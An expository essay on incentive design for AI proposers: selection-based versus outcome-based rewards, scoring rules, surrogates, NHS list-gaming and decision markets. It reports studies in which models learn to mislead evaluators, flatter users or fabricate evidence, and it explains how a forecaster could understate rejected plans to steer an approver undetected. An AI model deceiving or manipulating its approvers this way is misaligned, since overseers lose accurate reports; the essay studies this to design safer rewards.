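# Rewarding AI proposers for realized outcomes instead of for being selected

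## Proposers, approvers and scoring rules

An AI proposer is a system that submits a plan, a forecast of the plan's results, or both to an approver. The approver, which may be a person, a committee or another AI system, decides what to do. In the simplest arrangement, several proposers submit rival plans for the same problem, the approver adopts one, and everyone later sees the results. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives examples such as a model recommending which vendor to hire, a research agent proposing an experiment, and a provider on an agent marketplace suggesting a plan and predicting whether it will work.

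Whoever sets up such an arrangement has to choose how to reward the proposers. The reward may be money or a training signal, which is a number that a learning algorithm uses to make a model more likely to repeat what it just did. Most of the theory concerns paid human experts, but it applies to AI proposers to the extent that they act as if they were maximizing their expected reward.

### The open agency model

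The idea of building advanced AI around separate proposers and approvers owes much to Eric Drexler's "open agency model". In an open agency, people give goals as prompts to generative models, which return many different plans. Other models criticize and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out bounded tasks with budgets and schedules, while further systems monitor the work. Most of the plans are discarded, which Drexler regards as routine. He was arguing against a picture common in AI safety writing, in which one system holds its own goals, makes plans that nobody else can read, and carries them out.

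The model separates roles. One very capable system could fill several of them, so the division of labor does not depend on keeping any component weak. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, points out that large human projects already work this way, with planning teams generating alternatives and decision-makers comparing them and choosing.

The open agency model is attractive for safety because somebody can read a plan and reject it before it is carried out. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That seems right, but rewarding a proposer for getting past this filter encourages it to explain well, which is a different skill from planning well. The open agency model does not specify how to reward the models that propose plans.

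### What a reward for selection pays for

If a proposer receives 1 when the approver adopts its plan and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability of adoption given the submission. This reward doesn't depend on the plan's actual result. The plan's quality increases it only as far as the approver can perceive that quality, and anything else that makes adoption more likely, such as a confident tone, an omitted risk or an invented precedent, increases it in the same way.

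Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the problem down for the simpler case of a judge who accepts or rejects answers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge's acceptance rate is then

*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

which exceeds the true accuracy *a* by (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*. Training that pushes the acceptance rate up can do it by raising *a*, so that the model is right more often, or by raising *f*, so that its errors are more convincing. The reward is the same either way. The gap can never be larger than 1 − *a*, which means that the exposure is greatest on problems where the proposer is usually wrong. Those tend to be the hard problems, where an approver is also least able to check.

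Della Penna's rule for paid advice is that advisers should be free to influence the decision but should not help produce the standard by which they are later graded. Payment for selection breaks this rule about as completely as possible, because the decision that the adviser's report is meant to influence also determines the payment.

Replacing the human approver with an AI system does not obviously help. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), small OpenAI models chose between pairs of software tools based on short listings that differed in one respect. The models gave a checkable specification no more weight than empty praise such as "world-class". The order of the listings also affected every model's choice, with some favoring the first tool and others the second.

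### Evidence that approval rewards teach persuasion

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on this point, though it has not aged well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains a language model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. After this training, human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that they accepted rose by 24.1 points on the stories and 18.3 points on the programs.

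Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code, and their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious faults. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, and the model in training saw only a fragment, which was too short to determine the answer in roughly 86 to 88% of cases. When the reviewers supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent misleading disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups, without human evaluators, and they do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the original effect sizes are not safe to rely on. The work does support a narrower lesson, that when neither the model nor its judge has the means to tell right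 from wrong, the model can learn little except how to sound right. Approvers of plans are often in that position, because the outcomes that would show whether a plan is good have not happened yet.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The small-scale tests before launch looked fine because they also measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after release.

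Later controlled experiments isolate the incentive better. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a courtroom game from historical London trials. A small language model acts as prosecutor and works from a fixed list of evidence, so fabrications are easy to spot. Another model acts as juror and reports its probability of conviction after each turn. The only substantive reward was the change in the juror's belief. After 100 training steps against a juror that began at 0.1, both main prosecutor models moved the juror's belief by 0.86, up from 0.49 and 0.37. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutor used false information more often against skeptical jurors, in nearly all games against a stubborn juror compared with 73% against a neutral one.

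Wei and colleagues also found that honest tactics such as logical argument were associated with larger shifts in belief. So the reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, and training reinforced whatever worked.

Competition between proposers does not remove the problem. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two copies of a model write rival sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, let a simulated audience pick, and trained the model on the winning text. Nine of ten measures of harmful content rose, while the tenth, disinformation in a Llama model's social media posts, fell. The increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. For example, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%. The audiences were language models, but in a check on one sales model, human participants also preferred the trained version's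 text in 56% of 925 comparisons.

Zhou's experiment trained a model on grade-school mathematics, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. The experiment also has the most useful control, in which the same model was rewarded for matching the correct answer. Accuracy then rose slightly, and the judge overstated it by only as much as before training. The reward, not the training method, therefore caused the wider gap between acceptance and accuracy. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With normal reasoning, the gap shrank to around 0.1, as the formula predicts.

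One response is to improve the approver. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. This works for arithmetic because the judge can do the calculation itself. An approver choosing between plans usually can't work out their results on its own, since it would then have little need for proposers.

The closest thing to a direct comparison for advice is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained one shopping assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after learning something about how the purchase turned out. In a study with 200 people, the two assistants earned almost identical immediate satisfaction scores, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, so an approver who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer either.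 But 64% of buyers who used the first assistant regretted their purchase, compared with 23% of those who used the second. On a scale where buying an unsuitable product counts as −1 and buying nothing as 0, the first assistant's customers averaged −0.16 and the second's averaged 0.43.

### Scoring a forecast

One can reward a proposer for the outcome of its plan rather than for getting the plan approved. The proposer might receive a share of the value the plan produces, or it might state in advance how likely the plan is to succeed and receive a reward based on the forecast's accuracy. The second option needs a formula that gives the proposer its highest expected reward when it reports the probability it actually believes.

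Such a formula is called a scoring rule. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a forecast, which gives a probability for each possible outcome, and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. The rule is proper if no report gives a forecaster a higher expected score than its true belief. This is a weak requirement, since paying everyone five dollars whatever they report satisfies it. The rule is strictly proper if the true belief gives a higher expected score than every other report.

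A scoring rule can easily reward false confidence. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $9 for correctly judging whether a program worked with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect judgment. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether the program worked would expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and warned readers not to treat the stated confidences as probabilities.

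The quadratic score is a standard strictly proper rule. It equals twice the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast:

*S* = 2*p*(what happened) − Σ*p*².

Take a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7 and cloudy with probability 0.3. An honest report has squares summing to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. It scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if the sun shines and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. Other reports do worse:

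| Reported chance of sun | Score if sunny | Score if cloudy | Expected score (belief 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Exaggeration raises the score on sunny days, but by less than it costs on cloudy ones. The pattern holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected score with two outcomes works out as

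*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The report *p* appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. The rest depends only on the belief *q* and is larger when that belief is more one-sided. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.50 on a coin toss and 1 on a certainty.

All of this assumes that *q* stays fixed when the forecaster changes *p*. That is a safe assumption for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. But a proposer's forecast can determine which plan the approver adopts, and therefore which event the rule scores. A strictly proper rule can then reward a distorted report.

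### The hospital example

A hospital must choose between two plans for clearing a backlog of patients. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25. Success is worth 100 to the hospital and failure is worth nothing, so plan A has an expected value of 50 and plan B has an expected value of 25. Each plan comes from a different AI proposer. Both proposers know the probabilities, but the hospital's management, which is the approver, knows only what the proposers report.

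If the hospital pays a fixed fee to whichever proposer it selects, the proposer of plan B does best by making plan B look better than plan A. If the hospital then selects plan B, the proposer collects the whole fee and the hospital loses 25 in expectation. The hospital may not notice the loss, because plan B clears the backlog one time in four and plan A would have failed half the time. The hospital could instead ask both proposers for conditional forecasts, each stating the probability that the backlog clears if the hospital adopts a given plan, and score the forecasts once the result is known.

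But the hospital can carry out only one of the plans. The rejected plan never produces a result, so the hospital can't score forecasts about it.

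## Choosing which outcome to reward and when to measure it

Even for the plan it adopts, the hospital has to decide which outcomes to measure and when. The reward can reflect only the effects that are measured and have occurred by then. So if two plans are equally good, the proposer gets a larger reward for the one whose benefits come early and are easy to measure. The same is true of a plan whose harms come late or go unrecorded.

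### Two plans read at three dates

Suppose that the hospital is now comparing a fast plan with a slow one. The fast plan shortens hospital stays to free up beds. The waiting list falls within three months, but some patients go home too early and return over the next two years. The slow plan trains a second surgical team. Count each extra patient treated as 1 and each extra readmission as −2, because a readmission harms the patient and also takes a bed that someone else needed. With invented figures, the running totals are:

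| Months after adoption | Fast plan: patients treated | Fast plan: readmissions | Fast plan: net value | Slow plan: patients treated (no readmissions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 100 |
| 12 | 900 | 100 | 700 | 500 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 900 |

If the hospital pays a share of net value at three months, the fast plan earns its proposer six times as much as the slow plan would. The fast plan is still worth more at twelve months, but by 24 months the slow plan is worth more than twice as much. If the totals change steadily during the second year, the slow plan overtakes the fast one in the sixteenth month.

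If the hospital bases the reward on the number of patients treated and ignores readmissions, the fast plan scores higher at every date, including the last, when it leads 1,000 to 900. The reward reflects the harm only if the hospital includes readmissions in the measure and waits until they have occurred to take it.

Liang and colleagues' experiment with shopping assistants showed that the timing of the rating matters in AI training too. But it compared two rating times on one kind of task, so it does not show whether models trained on checkable results improve less at work whose results are slow or hard to grade.

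### Effort that the measure misses

A proposer also decides how to divide its effort while making a plan. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher paid according to students' test scores, who may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills the test covers.

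Let *t*₁ be effort on a measured task, such as finding ways to shorten the list, and *t*₂ be effort on an unmeasured one, such as checking the plan for later harm. The agent receives a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance, which equals *t*₁ plus random noise. Effort costs the agent *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The agent adds measured effort until one more unit would cost it α. The model assumes people do some work without extra pay, so the agent also adds unmeasured effort until one more unit would begin to cost it something. If the tasks compete for attention, more work on the first makes each unit of the second more costly, so the agent does less of the second.

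The employer's best choice of α is then

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the employer. The *C* terms are second derivatives of the cost function, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The denominator makes the reward weaker the more the agent dislikes risk (*r*) and the noisier the measure is (σ²).

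Suppose there is no noise, and each unit of work on the waiting list is worth 4 to the hospital but displaces half a unit of checking. If checking were worthless, the best α would be 4. If a unit of checking is worth 6, the best α is 4 − 3 = 1. At 8 the best α is zero, and above 8 it is negative, which would mean penalizing a result that the hospital wants. Counting the waiting list more accurately would not change these figures, because the problem is that nobody measures checking.

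In Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case, a building contractor can shift attention freely between working carefully, which the homeowner cannot measure, and finishing on time. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to neglect care entirely. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favor either task and will divide the time as instructed. A fixed reward is less useful for training an AI proposer, because it gives the learning algorithm nothing to reinforce and leaves the model with whatever habits it already had.

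The model also applies to timing, if the measured task is this quarter's output and the unmeasured task is the upkeep of an asset whose value changes slowly. The best contract again pays a fixed wage if the employer owns the asset, but strong rewards for output are safer if the worker owns it, because the worker then loses money by neglecting it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. An AI proposer is normally in the manager's position, since the hospital and its patients bear the long-run effects.

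Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, examines the related case where the performance measure differs from the goal. Paying on such a measure generally gives imperfect incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk, and the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the goal. A measure is useful to reward if the actions that raise it also advance the goal. A past correlation between the two is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because rewarding the measure can change how people raise it. Waiting lists may have shrunk for years mainly because hospitals treated people, but once hospitals are paid for shorter lists, deleting names may be the easiest way to shorten them.

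### Waiting, or paying in stages

The hospital could fix this by paying on net value at 24 months, but it would then learn nothing for two years about which proposers to trust, and the proposer would have to wait for its money. By then, unrelated events would also have blurred the result, and an AI model might be obsolete.

Some theory supports waiting for the final outcome before paying a reward. In the earlier model on which Holmstrom and Milgrom build, an agent works continuously and watches results arrive, and the efficient contract pays only on the final total. However, they describe that model as best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, with profits that build up through steady effort. It therefore doesn't clearly apply to a plan whose harms emerge after the work is finished.

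Staged payment is a compromise. Suppose that the hospital bases a fraction *w* of the payment on the three-month reading and the rest on the 24-month reading, and that the proposer values a later dollar at δ times an early one. In units of net value, the two plans are worth

fast: 600*w* + 400δ(1 − *w*)

slow: 100*w* + 900δ(1 − *w*).

A proposer will choose the slow plan when *w*, the weight on the early reading, is less than δ/(1 + δ). That limit is one half for a patient proposer (δ = 1) and one third for one that values later money half as much as early money (δ = 0.5). So the hospital has to know roughly how impatient its proposers are. The more impatient a proposer is, the less weight the hospital can safely put on the early reading, even though impatient proposers most want early money.

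The hospital could also treat the early payment as an advance and correct it at 24 months. The fast plan's proposer would collect on 600 and later repay on 200, while the slow plan's would collect on 100 and then on another 800. This favors the slow plan as long as δ is above one half. The correction also requires that the proposer still exist in two years and be able to repay.

### Predicting the long run from early results

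If nobody wants to wait, the hospital can pay on early results that predict the later ones. Statisticians call such a stand-in a surrogate, as when a cancer trial uses tumor size in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction:

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

the expected long-run outcome *Y* for someone with early results *s* and background characteristics *x*. One first estimates this relationship from older records that contain both early and late results. One then applies it to the early results of the new program and compares the average prediction for people in the program with the average for people outside it.

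Their test case is a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which assigned people at random and tracked them for nine years. The program raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The effect was large at first and then faded, so treating the average over the first six quarters as permanent would have given an estimate of 11.7 points. The surrogate index, built from the same six quarters and from records of three other California sites, gave an estimate of 6.1 points, but only 1.1 points when it used one quarter of data.

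The method depends on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that people with the same background characteristics, whether in the program or outside it, do not differ in other ways that affect the results. Random assignment guarantees this. Surrogacy requires that the program affect the long-run outcome only through the early results in the index. Comparability requires that early results predict the long-run outcome in the new setting as they did in the old records.

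Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail for proposers. Suppose that in past plans each patient cleared by month three was associated with 1.5 units of value at 24 months. An index based only on that count would predict 900 for the fast plan and 150 for the slow one, but the true values are 400 and 900. The index leaves out the harm the fast plan does through early discharge and the good the slow plan does through training. Adding readmissions within 30 days and the number of surgeons in training would help. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement without raising interest in the product. Clickbait would inflate an index less if the index also included time spent on the seller's website.

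When the early and late results come from separate datasets, no test of the data can detect that the assumptions have failed. Athey and colleagues also prove that if surrogacy may fail by any amount and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with every possible effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes can also make a surrogate overstate long-run effects, even when the early results carry the whole effect. In the worst case, the early measure rises while the long-run outcome falls.

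Online platforms have the most experience choosing what to measure and when, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about long-run use. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, a decision made at two weeks would have matched one made at two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests outweighs the reliability lost by making them shorter.

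The choice of early measure still matters. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a customer-targeting policy optimized on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. But after the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates of the program's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

The exceptions Sigerson and colleagues list look a lot like the fast plan. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, it lost 0.5% of watch time at three weeks, but by three months watch time had risen above the comparison group's.

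A 95% agreement rate among ordinary product changes is also too optimistic for plans from a proposer rewarded on the surrogate, since that proposer gains by searching for the 5% of cases where the surrogate and the outcome disagree. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team can raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, which breaks the relationship. The participants agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. For the hospital, that means following some adopted plans for the full two years, even if it rewards the proposer on earlier results.

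### Paying on a later forecast

The hospital could instead ask an independent forecaster at month six to predict net value at month 24, and pay the proposer a share of the prediction. By month six, the forecaster can see early readmissions and the progress of the surgical training. If the prediction is the true expected value given what is known at that point, then on the day of the proposal, the expected prediction equals the expected final result. A proposer that cares only about expected payment and doesn't discount later payments should therefore rank plans as it would if paid at month 24, but it is paid 18 months sooner.

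Della Penna lists better-informed later reports and later audits among the things an adviser's pay can be based on. The rule against advisers shaping their own grades applies here too, so the proposer should not write the month-six progress summary. The forecaster also needs a reason to be accurate, which usually means scoring it at 24 months. The forecaster then has the long wait instead of the proposer, and may be better able to bear it.

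### Constraints and weaker rewards

A side constraint rules out a harm without requiring anyone to assign it a value. If the hospital pays at twelve months but pays nothing when a plan has caused more than 50 extra readmissions, the fast plan earns nothing and the slow plan wins, a year before the plans' net values would show the difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as substitutes for rewards and expect employers to rely on them most where performance is hard to measure. However, a constraint covers only harms that someone thought of. A fixed limit can also block a plan that treats thousands more patients but causes 51 extra readmissions, and it encourages plans that stay just under the limit.

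The multitask model's remedy is to weaken the reward, which helps when the proposer can shift effort gradually from one kind of work to another. But if the proposer already has both plans ready and cares only about the reward, weakening it does nothing, because 1% of 600 is still more than 1% of 100. The hospital then has to change what it measures or when it measures it, or stop rewarding results.

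Another option is to split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker incentives. The hospital could reward one AI system for ideas that shorten the list and assign the search for later harms to a second system whose reward doesn't depend on the list.

The hospital could also add human judgment to the count. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how subjective and objective measures can reinforce each other. An employer can break a promise to pay a subjective bonus, but better objective measures can make the relationship valuable enough that the employer keeps the promise. For AI proposers, though, any weight on judgment brings back some reward for persuasion. Asking the proposers which outcomes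 matter has a similar weakness, because they would be helping to set the standard for their own reward.

### Spotting a gamed measure

England's National Health Service (NHS) ran a scheme similar to the hospital example in 2025–26. It paid hospitals and other providers for "validation", which means checking waiting lists for people who should no longer be on them. Stuart Andrew, the Conservative health spokesman, collected ministers' answers about the scheme in a letter to the statistics regulator. Providers received £33 for each wait they ended above an agreed baseline, a total of £32.5 million over the year. The health department had no central count of how many entries validation had removed.

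Some of this cleaning is useful, because lists contain duplicates and people who were already treated elsewhere. But the payment per removal is the same whether the entry was a duplicate or a patient who still needs surgery. HSJ, a health trade journal, reported concerns that the scheme could be "wide open to gaming".

One check is whether the measure moved by more than its known causes can explain. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, took each month's list, added new referrals, subtracted completed cases and compared the total with the next month's published list. The published list was consistently shorter. Over two years, an average of 244,578 entries a month disappeared without a recorded completion. The whole list fell by only 29,814 between April and May 2025, and in May hospitals completed 86 cases for every 100 new referrals.

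That gap does not prove gaming, because unreported removals long predate the payments. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) reports that they averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. A change that coincides with a payment or a deadline is more suspicious. Ministers estimated about 250,000 more removals during a validation drive between April and June 2025 than in the same weeks a year earlier. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* reports that the NHS met its 2025–26 waiting-time target, and that experts attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of unreported removals. Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* describes a "last minute scramble" before the same deadline, though it blames thinly spread funding for the lack of steady progress.

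A designer can make gaming easier to spot by tracking some related measures that don't affect the payment. If the list shrinks while operations, readmissions and repeat referrals stay the same, the proposer has probably found a way to shorten the list without getting more patients treated. An AI proposer with access to the records might alter the number directly. The most direct check is to follow up a random sample of the patients removed from the list and find out how many still needed treatment. Ministers' answers to Andrew and other members of parliament did not include that figure.

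## How unscored rejected plans distort forecasts

Suppose one AI proposer forecasts the results of both of the hospital's original plans. The hospital adopts the plan with the higher forecast and, once it sees the result, rewards the proposer with the quadratic score on that forecast. The proposer gets no reward for the other forecast. It aims only to maximize its score, regardless of which plan the hospital carries out.

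If the proposer honestly reports 0.5 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B, the hospital adopts A and the proposer expects a score of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. But if the hospital adopted B, an honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The expected score is higher for B because the proposer can be more confident that B will fail than it can be about either outcome of A. The proposer can therefore raise its expected score by reporting, say, 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, which leads the hospital to adopt B, the worse plan.

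The proposer could also get B adopted by overstating it, but then the hospital would score the false number. Reporting 0.51 for B would lower the proposer's expected score to about 0.49, less than it would get by reporting honestly. Understating A doesn't lower the score, because the hospital never tries A. The lie is also very hard to catch. Plans like B succeed about a quarter of the time, as the proposer said, so an audit that compared past forecasts with results would make the proposer look honest.

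Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that conditional forecasts can be right even when they affect policy, but that a forecaster may still gain by getting one of them wrong. For example, if officials impose social distancing whenever someone predicts many Covid cases, an unconditional prediction of many cases can lead to distancing that makes it wrong, but a forecast of cases with distancing and another of cases without it can both be right.

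If each proposer forecasts only its own plan, it still has a reason to lie, though the lie changes. When a rejected plan scores zero, B's proposer expects zero from an honest forecast, which would get B rejected, and about 0.49 from claiming 51%, so it overstates. If the hospital instead uses the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared error, rejection guarantees the best possible score of zero, so each proposer would rather have its own plan rejected.

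### The pull towards predictable plans

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, first formalized the problem. Their example has the same two chances of success as the hospital's plans but uses a logarithmic score. Take one plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. An honest forecaster then expects

plan A: 1 + log 0.5 ≈ 0.70

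plan B: 1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

Plan B also wins under the Brier score, where Boeken and colleagues calculate an expected score of −0.25 for A and −0.19 for B. They give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on one highway hard to predict. The forecaster can announce a terrible jam there to send drivers to a road that is easier to predict, and then get a good score for predicting traffic on that road.

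The forecaster's preference for predictable plans does harm only when the worse plan is more predictable. If one plan succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, the better plan is more predictable, and the forecaster has no reason to lie. If the chances are 60% and 30%, the worse plan is more predictable. For two plans under the quadratic score, the forecaster prefers the worse one exactly when their chances of success add up to less than 1.

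The incentive is worst on hard problems. If every plan is more likely to fail than to succeed, the proposer prefers the plan most likely to fail. In the hospital example, it could expect a score of 0.98 by adding a third plan with a 1% chance of success and reporting less than 1% for both A and B. Smaller rewards would not help, for the same reason as with the fast and slow plans.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) tested whether trained models would learn this distortion. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, small models forecast the results of each action, and a simulated approver chose one, favoring actions with higher expected value. Training rewarded accuracy only on the chosen action. The models became very accurate on whichever action the approver took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and around that point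 the approver's gains levelled off. The distortion reinforced itself because a model with a worse forecast for an action gained more from steering the approver away from that action and less from improving the forecast.

Hudson built the forecast's influence on the choice into the training calculation. The result therefore shows what happens when training rewards that influence, but not how often ordinary training would reward it by accident.

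### Why changing the formula is not enough

The natural response is to look for a better scoring rule. Othman and Sandholm proved two results that limit the search.

If a hospital always adopts one plan outright, with no lottery, no scoring rule can make honesty about every plan strictly best for the proposer. Suppose two possible proposers both believe that plan A has a 0.5 chance of success, but one believes that plan B's chance is 0.25 and the other believes it is 0.30. The hospital adopts A whichever of these numbers a proposer reports for B. For honesty to be strictly best, the first proposer must expect a higher score from reporting 0.25 than from reporting 0.30, and the second must expect the reverse. But only A's result will be seen, and the two proposers agree about A, so each report has the same expected score for both of them. Reporting 0.25 therefore can't be better for one and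 worse for the other.

This argument holds for any formula, including one that uses the forecast for B. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result to markets and to every decision rule that can leave some plan with no chance of adoption. A lottery can avoid the problem by giving every plan some chance.

The hospital might accept false forecasts about rejected plans if it always adopted the best plan and got an honest forecast of that one. Othman and Sandholm call a scoring rule quasi-strictly proper if it guarantees both. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule does so when the approver picks the plan with the highest forecast.

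Under a symmetric scoring rule, a forecast of 0.7 for success earns as much when the plan succeeds as a forecast of 0.7 for failure earns when the plan fails. The quadratic, logarithmic and Brier scores are all symmetric. Hudson notes that such rules are attractive for AI because nobody has to specify how much each outcome is worth.

A symmetric rule pays the same amount, *c*, for a report of 0.5 whether the plan succeeds or fails, because that report gives both outcomes the same probability. The honest forecast for plan A is 0.5, so it earns exactly *c*. If the hospital adopted B, the proposer could also report 0.5 and be sure of *c*. But the rule is meant to pay more on average for an honest report about the adopted plan than for any other report, so the honest forecast of 0.25 for B must earn more than *c* on average. The proposer therefore does better if the hospital adopts B, and can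 make that happen by reporting less than 0.25 for A.

That proof assumes that the score ignores forecasts about rejected plans. This assumption is harmless, because Boeken and colleagues show that for honesty to be optimal, those forecasts can affect the score only by influencing which plan the approver adopts. A designer can, however, give up the assumption of symmetry, and Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that leads the forecaster to choose the best plan.

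Rejecting a plan can also hide what a forecast left out. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) considers a company choosing between its old software and an update. The old software has a 25% chance of a minor failure and a 5% chance of a major one, while the update has a 5% chance of a minor failure and a 20% chance of a major one. Given all the details, the company values the old software at 7.6 and the update at 7.45. If the forecaster reports only the total chance of failure, 30% for the old software and 25% for the update, and the company assumes that half of any failures are major, it values the old software at 7.1 and the update at 7.83.

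Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single forecaster to give the simplest summary that contains everything relevant to the decision. The crudest summary is sometimes enough, and the rule must then give it the top score. But the forecaster can submit the same summary when it isn't enough, and the company can't tell the two cases apart.

### Markets that cancel bets on rejected plans

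Perhaps several forecasters could correct one another. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, traders bet on each plan separately. If the approver adopts a plan, a contract on it pays 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the approver rejects the plan, all bets on it are canceled and traders get their money back. The contract's price serves as a forecast of whether the plan would succeed if adopted, although people dispute whether it measures what the plan would cause or only what tends to go with its adoption.

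Othman and Sandholm give an example in which plan X trades at 0.8 and plan Y at 0.2. Suppose a trader agrees with the price of X but knows that Y would succeed with probability 0.75. If the trader honestly buys Y until its price reaches 0.75, the approver still adopts X, the market cancels the bets on Y, and the trader earns nothing for valuable information. The trader does better to keep buying until Y costs slightly more than 0.8, so that the approver adopts Y instead.

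Suppose the price rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 as the trader buys 0.6 of a contract. The average price is 0.5, so the purchase costs 0.30. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the trader expects to gain about 0.15. The trader overpays for the last part of the purchase, between 0.75 and 0.8, but loses only about 0.001 on it. The approver gets a plan that works 75% of the time instead of one that works 80%. The trader needs no stake in either plan to gain from this bad choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result to illustrate why using markets to make real decisions is hard.

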